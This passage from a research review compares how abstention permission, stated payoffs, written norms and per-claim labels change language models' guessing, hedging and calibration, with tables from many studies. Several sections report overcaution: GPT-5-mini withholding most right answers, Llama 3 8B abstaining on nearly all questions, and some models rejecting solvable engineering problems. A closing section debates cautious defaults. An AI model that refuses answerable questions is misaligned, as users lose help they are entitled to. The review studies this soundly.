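All four models scored highest with both the rubric and the check, so the rubric alone left room for improvement. Under a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.28 with the check alone and 0.18 with the rubric alone. Gemini 3 Pro also did better with the check alone (0.52) than with the rubric alone (0.46), while the two were about level for Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Stating the penalty takes much less computation, though, since the check needs two answers and a comparison for every question.

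When wrong answers carry no penalty, abstaining is pointless, so the researchers replaced the check with a version that picks the better of the two answers. Gemini 3 Pro's rise from 0.71 to 0.73 in this setting therefore comes from a second attempt, not from abstaining.

### Telling a model to guess

Instructions can also lower the threshold for answering. GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini in accuracy on SimpleQA when Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess. The full results show how many errors came with the additional correct answers.

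| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, ordinary | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

The instruction barely affected o4-mini, which already guessed on nearly every question. With it, GPT-5-mini went from abstaining on most questions to abstaining on almost none, and its errors nearly quadrupled.

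The two GPT-5-mini rows also show how well the model abstained when it wasn't told to guess. When told to guess, it gave about 6 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones per 100 questions. If its other answers were the same in both runs, it had been withholding about 73% of its wrong answers and 27% of its right ones. Only 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of those it gave without the instruction.

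With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the one-sentence instruction to guess would have lowered GPT-5-mini's score from about −5 to −55 points per 100 questions, roughly level with o4-mini's −56 in the ordinary run. This would have cancelled nearly all the benefit of the newer model's caution. A developer could do the same by accident, for example with a system prompt that requires a definite answer to every question.

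### Permission, payoffs and norms

The simplest instruction allows a model to say "I don't know" without specifying how unsure the model must be. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared this instruction with more elaborate prompts on PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many about little-known subjects. Models that abstained also had to give their best guess, so the researchers could count the right and wrong answers they had withheld.

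The permission prompt told the model to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know. A second prompt scored a right answer at 1 point and a wrong one at −1, and a third added 0.4 points for "I don't know". The fullest prompt kept those scores and added a system prompt with five norms: be truthful, treat topics with respect and humility, assume nothing without evidence, take responsibility for your words, and honour reason and clarity. All the prompts with scores also asked the model to state its confidence as a number.

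The results for GPT-5-mini were:

| Instruction | Coverage | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Difference | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 5% | 1% | 4 points | 53% |
| Permission | 29% | 88% | 53% | 35 points | 22% |
| Payoffs, nothing for abstaining | 85% | 25% | 4% | 21 points | 49% |
| Payoffs, 0.4 for abstaining | 69% | 48% | 10% | 38 points | 42% |
| The same payoffs and norms | 56% | 64% | 19% | 44 points | 36% |

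Every instruction made the model withhold a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. Permission to abstain reduced errors the most, but it also made the model withhold more than half of its right answers. The norms made the model withhold about 16 percentage points more of its wrong answers and 9 points more of its right ones, so they made it better at choosing which answers to withhold as well as more cautious.

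The prompt with the largest difference isn't always the best one to use. For every 100 questions, the permission prompt gave about 23 right answers and 6 wrong ones, while the prompt with payoffs and norms gave 36 right and 20 wrong. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses one, both prompts score about 16. If each wrong answer loses three points, the permission prompt scores about 3 and the prompt with payoffs and norms about −24. Someone for whom errors are especially harmful might reasonably prefer the permission prompt.

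The effect of permission to abstain also varies widely between models. With permission, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite abstained on about 30% of the questions, withholding 47% of its wrong answers and 16% of its right ones. The fullest prompt, with payoffs and norms, produced almost the same abstention rate, which makes the two prompts easier to compare. With that prompt, the model withheld 50% of its wrong answers and 12% of its right ones. Llama 3 8B, a model from 2024, abstained on 99.8% of the questions when given permission. The newer GPT-5-mini also abstained needlessly, though to a lesser degree.

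Part of the fuller prompt's advantage comes from asking the model to state its confidence. When Zong and colleagues removed that request but kept the payoffs and norms, GPT-5-mini's coverage fell from 56% to 25%, and the difference between the two shares fell from 44 to 30 points. Perhaps a model abstains less when it can give an answer and report low confidence in it. The permission prompt didn't ask for confidence, so the permission alone may not explain why it lost so many right answers.

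A developer can also have a program rank the answers by the model's stated confidence and withhold the least confident ones. At the same coverage as the fullest prompt, the ranking withheld 66% of GPT-5-mini's wrong answers and 18% of its right ones, slightly better than any of the instructions. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, the fullest prompt did better than the ranking.

How well an instruction to abstain at low confidence works depends largely on whether the model's stated confidence predicts accuracy. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that the stated confidence of Gemma 4 31B on SimpleQA had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.52 for telling right answers from wrong ones, which is close to chance. For the earlier Gemma 3 27B, the AUROC was about 0.55 for the same task but about 0.75 for predicting whether the model would abstain. Such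 models may follow the instruction easily and still withhold many right answers along with the wrong ones, because they give both similar confidence figures.

### Whether models follow the numbers

Announced payoffs imply an exact threshold. If abstaining earns a points and a wrong answer loses L, the expected score for answering has to exceed a, so the threshold becomes:

t = (L + a) / (1 + L)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and abstaining earns 0.4, the model should answer only when it is more than 70% sure. Zong and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the norms and the request for confidence the same. If GPT-5-mini had followed the payoffs, it would have answered fewer questions as that reward rose.

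| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 58.9% | 36.7% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 56.4% | 35.5% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 59.1% | 37.6% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 60.5% | 37.9% |

The share of questions answered hardly changed with the payoffs, and it was highest when they warranted the most caution. At a threshold of 90%, GPT-5-mini got 38% of its answers wrong, whereas a well-calibrated model that followed the rule would get no more than about 10% wrong.

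In tests without the norms, the model adjusted to more extreme payoffs less than it should have. With a penalty of 100 for a wrong answer, it should have answered only when more than 99% confident, but it withheld 47% of its wrong answers, compared with 48% when the penalty was 1. When abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer only 1, the model should never have answered. It became more cautious, but it still gave about two-thirds of its right answers and 22% of its wrong ones.

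Zong and colleagues conclude that the reward for abstaining is the most effective part of the payoff, but moderate changes in its size do little. It has an effect when the prompt introduces it or makes it enormous. GPT-5-mini seems to have treated the payoffs as a general hint to be cautious. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar result across several models and datasets. Raising the stated penalty from 0.1 to 100, which moves the threshold from 9% to 99%, had a negligible effect on the models' confidence and on their decisions to answer or abstain.

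These results are hard to reconcile with those of Kalai and colleagues, whose models did abstain more as the stakes rose. The wording may explain some of the difference. A rubric that gives 75% credit for abstaining practically states the threshold, whereas the model has to calculate it from a penalty of 3. The models Kumaran and colleagues tested also responded to thresholds stated as percentages in the prompt. But wording can't explain all of the difference, because Kalai and colleagues got similar results when they described the scoring as a penalty.

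The amount of reasoning may matter more. Kalai and colleagues left their models' reasoning at the default setting, while Zong and colleagues set GPT-5-mini's to the minimum, leaving it little room for arithmetic. Nobody has yet varied only the amount of reasoning, so this is a guess. In the meantime, a developer who wants a 75% threshold has good reason to write "75%" in the prompt and then check how often the answers are right.

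### What stays the same when the threshold moves

Zong and colleagues collected a best guess after every abstention, so they could also measure what share of questions a model would have got wrong if it had answered them all. For GPT-5-mini, this was 55.5% without the norms and 55.0% with them. The norms changed which answers reached the user but barely changed the model's underlying accuracy.

However, an instruction can also make the guesses themselves worse. When the researchers kept only the norm against making assumptions without evidence, the figure rose to 61.4%. The model may have put less effort into guesses that the instruction seemed to discourage. The selective risk of its surfaced answers still fell to 36.5%, from 41.8% with no norms.

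When a model knows very little about a subject, moving the threshold for answering barely lowers its error rate. On SimpleQA-Verified, a harder set of questions, 87.3% of GPT-5-mini's answers were wrong with no special instruction. With payoffs and norms, it withheld 28% of its wrong answers and 17% of its right ones, and 87.1% of the answers it gave were still wrong. With permission to abstain, it answered only 16% of the questions, and 82% of those answers were wrong. These figures are consistent with the previous section's point that an instruction can't filter out errors the model makes with high confidence.

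The same test shows why results from different studies should be compared with caution. With no special instruction, GPT-5-mini answered all of these questions, although it had abstained on 63.2% of SimpleQA in Kalai and colleagues' ordinary run. Zong and colleagues' plain prompt required every reply to begin with "Answer:", which may have worked like an instruction to guess. The minimal reasoning could also be responsible. It is also uncertain which model was tested, because the appendix to *I-CALM* lists the access code for GPT-5.5 beside the name GPT-5-mini.

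### Abstaining when a supplied text lacks the answer

Instructions to abstain work much better when the evidence is in the prompt. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) tested this on 50 questions. Ten came with a text that contained the answer. The other 40 called for abstention because the text was missing or irrelevant, covered the right topic without giving the answer, or contained two contradictory sources, or because the prompt demanded a confident reply to an unanswerable question.

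The tested models are old, and the best of them, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, date from 2024. Without an instruction, these two gave unsupported answers to 30% and 38% of the 50 questions. A system prompt telling them to abstain when the evidence was insufficient reduced both figures to zero. Each model also refused one of the ten questions it could have answered, so the study reports a needless abstention rate of 10%. With only ten questions, the true rate could be from under 1% to about 45%. Later results confirm that needless abstention is a real problem, since permission to abstain made GPT-5-mini withhold more than half of its right answers on PopQA.

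Even so, withholding every unsupported answer while losing one right answer in ten is far more selective than anything in the PopQA results. This is probably because a model can check a supplied passage for the answer but cannot search its own memory in a comparable way. The test also favoured a cautious prompt, because abstaining was correct on four-fifths of the questions.

Hintsanen compared the instruction with an automatic gate, which blocked answers using a single score. The score combined whether the model's repeated answers disagreed, whether rephrasing the question changed the answer, and how few words the answer shared with the supplied text. The gate never blocked an answerable question. But when two sources contradicted each other, it let through 70% of the unsupported answers from both GPT-4o models, because they kept quoting the same source. The gate failed because it measured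 the model's consistency and did not check for contradictions. The instruction prevented all of these answers, which was possible because the contradiction was visible in the text. Newer models can be just as consistent when they are wrong, as Yax and colleagues found with Qwen3.5-9B.

A second test shows how the same instruction could do harm elsewhere. Hintsanen gave the models 100 questions from TruthfulQA with no accompanying text and counted every answer, right or wrong, as a hallucination. GPT-4o got a perfect score by abstaining on all 100. But TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, and a model like GPT-4o could have answered many of the questions correctly from memory. A hospital that wants answers only from its own guidelines would welcome this behaviour. A general chatbot that behaved this way would needlessly abstain on many questions, as GPT-5-mini later did with the bare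 permission prompt.

Hintsanen used only one wording of the instruction. Paraphrasing changed Gemma's behaviour substantially in Kumaran and colleagues' tests, so developers should try several wordings before relying on one.

### Asking the same question in two ways

A developer can also compare a model's answers to decide when it should abstain, without asking it to judge its own certainty. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked a model each question directly and then as a series of smaller steps. For "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city?", the model had to list the founding members, name their capitals, and pick the northernmost. If the two final answers differed, the system replaced the direct answer with "I don't know".

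The method assumes that a model should reach the same answer by either route if it knows the facts, while a guess is more likely to change. It resembles the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues used, except that the second attempt takes a different route instead of repeating the first.

Madhwal and colleagues tested nine models on 1,433 questions that required combining several facts, drawn from six collections. They compared the method with a prompt that let the model say "I don't know" and included 15 examples from its own record. Eleven examples showed questions the model had answered correctly, and the other four replaced its wrong answer with "I don't know". They also tried asking the model whether it was sure and withholding the answer if it said no.

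They report AUROC, which for a simple choice between answering and abstaining converts directly into the difference between the two shares:

wrong answers withheld − right answers withheld = 2 × AUROC − 1

Converted in this way, the results for GPT-5.1, the newest model they tested, were:

| Question set | Permission with examples | "Are you sure?" | Disagreement between direct and step-by-step answers |
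|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 28 points | 32 points | 62 points |
| CRAG | 40 points | 48 points | 34 points |
| FRAMES | 12 points | 34 points | 42 points |
| HotpotQA | 42 points | 34 points | 58 points |
| Mintaka | 20 points | 32 points | 30 points |
| MuSiQue | 14 points | 22 points | 44 points |

(The last column uses the version in which the model sees all the steps at once.)

When given permission to abstain, the model always withheld a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones, but the gap was small on three of the six datasets, even when the prompt included examples. Withholding answers when two routes disagreed was more selective on every dataset except CRAG, where GPT-5.1 often reached the same wrong answer by both routes. Asking "Are you sure?" caught some of those errors. When Madhwal and colleagues withheld any answer that failed either test, the gap on CRAG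 rose to 62 points.

Asking "Are you sure?" worked better in this test than as a challenge in conversation, where it led GPT-5.2 to abandon more than half of its right answers. Here the model only had to say whether it stood by its answer, so it couldn't replace a right answer with a wrong one. The two tests also used different models and questions, so the difference in results may have other causes.

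The results probably overstate how well the step-by-step method would work in practice, because the researchers checked every set of steps by hand before using it. An ordinary system would have to write its own steps, and a bad plan could make a right answer look unreliable. The method also used 5.6 times as many tokens as a direct question, while permission with examples used 1.2 times as many. Permission with examples may be good enough for a chatbot answering casual questions.

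Taking a question step by step helped weaker models find right answers. For GPT-5.1, showing all the steps at once changed accuracy by between −1.2 and +3.2 points, depending on the question set. Madhwal and colleagues examined cases in which a leading model's direct and step-by-step answers disagreed, and found that both were wrong in 67% of them. When both were wrong, abstaining was the right decision, and a better answer would have required facts that neither prompt could get from the model.

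## Telling a model how to word claims and report their evidence

Suppose an applicant to a British university asks a chatbot whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English test score they need, and whether a 70% average is enough. The chatbot's reference material covers only the degree and the test. If the chatbot declines to answer at all, the applicant misses two answers the material supports, but if it answers everything, it has to guess about the average.

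An instruction for such cases has to apply to each claim. It can require the model to answer only from a given text, quote its source, give a confidence figure, separate what it checked from what it inferred, or list what it did not examine.

### When the supplied text covers part of a question

In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) ran a pilot test with the admissions question and four similar ones. Each question had three parts and came with six versions of the reference material, each covering one, two or all three parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 and the older Llama 3.1 8B answered each of the 30 resulting cases five times.

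Some versions invited a conclusion that the material didn't support. One stated that visa holders must pay a healthcare surcharge and that their families have the same entitlement as they do, but not what the surcharge covers. A reader might assume from this that healthcare is free for the whole family once the surcharge is paid.

The basic prompt only introduced the reference material. A second version also told the model to answer only from that material and to say when the material did not cover part of the question. Haiku 4.5 then judged every part of every reply.

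| Outcome | Haiku 4.5, basic | Haiku 4.5, instructed | Llama 3.1 8B, basic | Llama 3.1 8B, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts: unsupported claim made | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered parts: answered, with an unsupported claim added | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered parts: not answered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |
| All parts: handled correctly | 54% | 99% | 44% | 87% |

Under the scoring rules, a model could signal a gap by saying "I don't know", referring the user elsewhere or leaving the part out. But Mohammadi writes that "a hedge does not cancel a claim", so "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" counted as a claim about X. Added claims counted against the model even if they were true, as did wording that strengthened the material, such as changing "may" to "will" or "most" to "all".

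Even by these rules, a short instruction removed nearly all the gap-filling, and it did not cause Haiku 4.5 to leave any covered part unanswered. Hintsanen found a similar effect in GPT-4o.

Most of the remaining errors were strengthened claims, often because the model had reduced the material to a yes or no. In one case, the material said that many job sites prohibit bots, but the model answered with an unqualified "No". In another, most programmes required a score of 6.5, but the model gave 6.5 as the score needed. An applicant could easily miss this error because the number does appear in the source.

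These errors are probably more common than the table suggests. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same replies, it found an added claim in 17% of covered parts rather than 2% for Haiku 4.5 under the instruction, and in 19% rather than 8% for Llama. The instruction still helped, because Sonnet's figures without it were 56% for Haiku and 41% for Llama. But Haiku's 10-point lead over Llama in overall accuracy under the basic prompt disappeared when Sonnet was the judge.

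Mohammadi also labelled 30 parts of the instructed replies without seeing the judges' verdicts, and agreed with Haiku on 20 and Sonnet on 22. Most disagreements were about strengthened wording. One person wrote the cases, the scoring rules and the hand labels, and both judges were Claude models. Gap-filling fell greatly according to both judges, but the exact rate of strengthening is uncertain.

### Changing the tone or changing the claim

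Models are at particular risk of strengthening claims when they summarize drug trials. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives the example of a trial in which weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. Mohammadi's results show that newer models still strengthen their sources' claims, though less blatantly.

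The following example, in which the drug, the trial and all the answers are invented, shows how two instructions might change such an answer. An abstract reports that 240 adults with mildly raised blood pressure took either talvexin or a placebo for 12 weeks. Systolic pressure, the higher figure in a reading, fell by 8 mmHg more with talvexin. Six of the 120 people taking talvexin reported dizziness, compared with four of the 120 taking the placebo. A user pastes in the abstract and asks what the trial found.

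| Instruction | Benefit | Safety | Strokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Talvexin is an effective treatment for high blood pressure. | It is safe. | It prevents strokes. |
| "Be careful." | Talvexin appears to be an effective treatment for high blood pressure. | It seems to be safe. | It may help prevent strokes. |
| "For each claim, name its source or mark it as inference." | Over 12 weeks, systolic pressure fell by 8 mmHg more than with a placebo in adults with mildly raised pressure (abstract). | Six of 120 people taking it reported dizziness, against four of 120 on the placebo (abstract). | Lower blood pressure usually means fewer strokes, so talvexin might prevent some (inference; the abstract does not mention strokes). |

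Telling the model to "be careful" makes the answer less certain, which is an improvement, but the answer still covers all high blood pressure, safety in general and strokes. All three claims also sound equally doubtful, although the first is based on a trial and the third has no basis in the abstract. The specific instruction changes which claims the answer makes. The abstract doesn't state that talvexin is safe, so a model that has to name a source can report only the dizziness figures about safety.

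A real model might follow either instruction badly. It could write "abstract" beside something it had inferred, so readers have to check the label as well as the claim, though the label does show them where to look. Neither Mohammadi nor Zhang and colleagues tested this exact instruction. The closest evidence is Zhang and colleagues' medical test, in which the quotations models attached to their claims often didn't fully support those claims.

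Marking inferences is also more permissive than Mohammadi's instruction. Under his rules, the sentence about strokes would be an unsupported claim even though it is labeled as an inference. The stricter rule might suit a clinic's advice service, while a researcher looking for ideas might want marked inferences.

A third instruction could require the model to say what it did not examine, for example by stating that it read only the abstract. This matters because abstracts can sound more certain than the papers they summarise. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a language model to rate how strongly papers stated their main result in the abstract and in the discussion. The model sometimes rated the abstract's statement as stronger. The study used one model and a few journals from a single publisher.

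A researcher can measure tone and content separately by splitting each answer into single claims and scoring each claim twice. The first score is for whether the source supports the claim, ignoring any hedges. The second is for how certain the wording sounds. In the talvexin example, the answer written under "be careful" sounds less certain but still contains three unsupported claims. The answer written under the specific instruction contains one, which is marked as an inference.

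The researcher should also count the supported claims that an instruction removes, since a model can avoid unsupported claims by saying less. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) used this kind of count to study how constraints on a reply affect its content. A language model listed the factual claims in ordinary replies and checked which ones also appeared in the constrained versions. Only 49.8% did, but the test covered just eight prompts.

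Automatic scoring can penalise the behaviour the instruction is meant to produce. RAGAS, a common tool, measures the share of a reply's statements that the supplied text supports. Mohammadi found that it marked down all 20 replies he tested, including five he had judged faultless, partly because it counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement.

### A confidence figure for each claim

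A model can state its confidence in each claim as a number instead of choosing hedges. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions and had them give a confidence figure with each answer. After dropping one disputed question, they found that the figures separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet.

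These results are much better than Gemma 4 31B's on SimpleQA, which were close to chance, but they rest on very few errors. DeepSeek got nine questions wrong and Sonnet eight. Each of DeepSeek's errors accounts for a ninth of the AUROC, so one more error made with high confidence could have lowered it noticeably. The questions were also easy for both models, which answered more than 90% of them correctly.

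Automatic marking failed DeepSeek on 14 questions, but four of those answers were right and a fifth was to the disputed question. In one case, the answer key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, while the model had correctly answered eight. An answer key that marks right answers as wrong can make a model seem more overconfident than it is.

Meyer and colleagues compared the stated figures with a consistency check, in which each model answered the question three more times. Agreement between the answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790. All three repeats matched the original answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Yax and colleagues found the same weakness in small models that reliably chose the same wrong option.

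The wording of the request also affected the model's stated confidence. The researchers kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence again in two equivalent ways, one of which asked for the chance of being wrong. Confidence changed by only 4 to 8 percentage points on average, but 4% to 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold. A program that showed users only answers above 80% would therefore have shown or withheld some answers depending on how a developer phrased the request.

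In a test of longer text, DeepSeek wrote five claims about each of 20 people and gave its confidence in each claim. Wikipedia supported 83 of the 100 claims, contradicted five and did not settle the other 12. Confidence averaged 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the contradicted ones, one of which was given at least 90%. Five false claims are too few to estimate how well confidence figures flag errors, but a reader who saw 83% beside a claim would probably not suspect it.

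### Matching words to confidence

Most users see a model's words, not numerical confidence scores, so it matters whether the model hedges the claims it is less sure of. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) measures this by comparing each claim's decisiveness with the model's confidence in it. Decisiveness is how certain the wording sounds, which another model scores from 0 to 1. Confidence is how consistently the model's answers agree with the claim when it answers the question 20 more times.

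faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model replies, "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", and we invent scores for its two claims. If the first claim has a decisiveness of 1 and a confidence of 1, its gap is 0. If the second has a decisiveness of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.8, its gap is 0.3. The reply's faithfulness is then 1 − (0 + 0.3)/2 = 0.85. It loses points because it hedges the date more than a confidence of 0.8 warrants. The score does not depend on whether the date is right.

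Liu and colleagues compared models by their average scores, giving each level of confidence equal weight. Without special instructions, 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 across ten datasets. A short request to express uncertainty raised scores on individual datasets by up to 0.2, and its exact wording made little consistent difference.

Longer system prompts did better. The most effective told the model that it was good at sensing its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedged language. Compared with no instruction, these prompts raised a model's average by up to 0.30, with little loss of accuracy. The researchers also tried the examples without the description of self-awareness, on questions from PopQA:

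| Model | Short request | With examples of hedges | With examples and self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |

In all four models, at least half of the gain came from prompts that only supplied examples of hedges.

The score alone can't show how much of the gain came from hedging the right claims and how much from hedging everything. A model that always sounds completely certain scores 0.5, because the gap between its decisiveness and its confidence averages 0.5 across all levels of confidence. But a model that gives every claim a decisiveness of 0.5, whether it is sure or not, has an average gap of only 0.25 and scores 0.75, which is as high as any result in the table. Human raters preferred the replies from the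 longer prompts 83% of the time, but that doesn't separate the two effects either.

Nearly all the models in the study date from 2024. In May 2026, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* put leading models at 0.5 to 0.7 on the same measure, so wording was still a weak guide to confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) revised the measure to average only over the range of confidence a model shows. A model that hedges everything equally could still score well on the revised measure.

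Well-placed hedges can also fail to convey the intended doubt because, as *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) points out, readers attach different probabilities to the same expression. The paper proposes rewriting a finished answer so that its wording matches a separate estimate of confidence, which can come from the model's token probabilities. The model would then not have to judge its confidence and choose its words in the same step.

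### When one label covers several answers

An answer can also contain the right warning and still give the wrong conclusion. In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 models engineering problems, some of which were physically impossible. One type had four questions about a steel beam. If the stated load was beyond the point of collapse, three questions still had answers, but the fourth, about the forces left in the beam after unloading, did not. The model had to label its whole reply either "solved" or "cannot solve".

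The strongest models needed no special instruction. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible problems in the main tests, and GPT-6-Astra rejected 69, without rejecting any of the 70 solvable ones. Claude Opus 5 rejected one of 20 impossible beam problems, although it could calculate the collapse load almost exactly when asked separately. In some replies it stated that the load exceeded the limit but still gave a figure for the fourth question and labelled the reply "solved", so software that read only the label would have passed the figure on.

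Yang and Wang then varied the instruction. The original told the model to decline if it could not give a valid answer. A reworded version told it to decline if any requested quantity had no valid value, and another asked for a separate label on each answer. On the same 20 impossible beams, Opus 5 rejected 3 with the original instruction, 10 with the rewording and 14 with separate labels. It rejected no solvable beams. In all 14 cases it rejected with separate labels, it withheld only the impossible answer and got the other three answers right.

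This apparently strong support for labelling each claim did not hold up on new problems. Opus 5 rejected four more impossible beams with separate labels than with the reworded instruction, but three fewer impossible disks (a second type of problem, about turbine disks spinning fast enough to burst). Gemini 3.8 Flash did equally well with either format on new beams. Separate labels may still help a reader see which answer is missing, but they did not reliably make the models notice when an answer should be missing.

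Two other changes worked much better. In the first, the prompt included a reference sheet that gave the limit and stated whether the load or speed was above or below it. Across three models, this produced 79 rejections out of 80 with one label and 80 out of 80 with separate labels. But the sheet practically stated the answer, so the models may have responded to the word "above" without applying the mechanics. GPT-6-Luna, the weakest of the three, also rejected at least half of the solvable disk problems whenever it had to give a full answer.

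The second change was to ask only whether the beam could carry the load, or whether the disk could reach the speed. Opus 5 rejected all 40 new impossible designs and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected all 20, with no false alarms. When asked for full answers with one label, Opus 5 had accepted 21 of the same 40 designs. It stated the violation in 10 of those 21 replies, and in 5 more it gave a limit below the stated load or speed.

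Yang and Wang suggest that software could ask the feasibility question before accepting a full answer. The same approach might work for other claims, such as asking "Does the abstract report any data on strokes?" before asking for a summary. But this extrapolates from two kinds of mechanics problem. GPT-6-Luna also still missed 6 of 20 impossible disks when asked only about feasibility.

Telling models that wrong answers would be penalized had mixed results. With this instruction, Opus 5 rejected all 18 impossible disk problems, up from 9, but Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 16 of 20 solvable beam problems.

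### Instructions that backfire

Asking a model for accuracy can make its summary less accurate. Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described whole groups instead of the people studied, used the present tense for a past result, or turned a finding into a recommendation. Overall, telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.9 compared with a plain request for a summary (95% interval 1.1 to 3.3).

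The effect varied between models. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. The next table gives the number of summaries that did.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but did not test, that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. A simpler possible explanation is that the word "inaccuracies" doesn't specify that the model should preserve the limits of a finding. "Bariatric surgery is associated with less cancer" contains no obvious error, even if the source reported only what was true of the patients in one study. Some of the counted changes are also mild, such as replacing "was associated" with "is associated".

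These models date from 2025 or earlier, and more recent results suggest that the same request can have the opposite effect. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asking for a scientifically accurate paragraph led models to add qualifications, some unfounded. But *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5 preferred sweeping present-tense statements for reporting science, while human respondents disliked them. A more specific instruction, such as "keep the study's population, dose and duration", would leave less room for interpretation. Peters and Chin-Yee similarly recommend that developers require the past tense for study results.

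Asking models for brief answers can also make them easier to mislead. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models questions based partly on satire and false reports, as part of *Phare*, a set of safety tests from the company Giskard. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. A misled model named Italy and described a secret agreement between the two governments. System prompts such as "Answer the question briefly" made 11 of the models significantly worse at resisting such questions, by up to 20%.

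*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) explains that correcting a false premise takes more words than going along with it. A model told to be brief can answer a question about a nonexistent plan by naming a country in one word, but it needs a sentence or two to explain that the plan does not exist. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it, for example by allowing extra words for corrections.

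Brevity may do less harm when the question is sound and the model has a text to work from. In a sample of 50 such questions, *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found that one-sentence answers scored 0.179 higher than detailed ones on faithfulness to the text. After adjustment for length, the detailed answers scored 0.110 higher. The adjusted figure is useful for comparing how carefully a model handles each claim, but a reader of the short answers would still have seen fewer unsupported statements because there was less to read.

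The same request can also have a much stronger effect on one model than another. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that an identical instruction shortened large models' replies by 60% and small models' replies by 15%. A developer who switches models may therefore get much shorter answers without changing the prompt.

Giskard's later results give little reason to assume that newer models no longer have the problem. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reported minimal or no improvement in hallucination resistance for GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro over their predecessors. Reasoning models were better at refuting false claims that a user stated outright, but no better when the falsehood was a premise of the question. Berenstein did not report how the newer models respond to a request for brevity, so a developer who wants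 short answers should test the prompt on questions with false premises before using it.

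## Making caution the default through training and written norms

If one sentence in a prompt can stop a model from guessing, a developer could save users from having to write it. The developer could put the sentence in every system prompt, or train the model to behave as though it were there.

### Arguments over a cautious default

Users rarely state what is at stake. Someone who asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller may be about to take it or may be checking a detail in a crime novel, and the question looks the same. Users also have trouble noticing a guess, since most of the wrong answers that Sadi and colleagues collected were stated without a hedge. People who think to add an instruction about uncertainty probably also think to check the answer, so leaving caution to the prompt mostly protects users who would have checked anyway.

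The main argument against making caution the default is that a cautious model withholds answers it would have got right, as GPT-5-mini did on PopQA when a prompt allowed it to say "I don't know". For a question about an old film, a guess with an even chance of being right may be more useful than no answer, and users who keep getting no answer may switch to a chatbot that gives one.

A cautious default can still allow exceptions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, separates fixed rules from defaults that users or developers can override. The developer of a quiz app could therefore instruct a model that is cautious by default to guess. The default matters most for people who never change it, presumably the majority.

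### How people rate "I am unable to answer"

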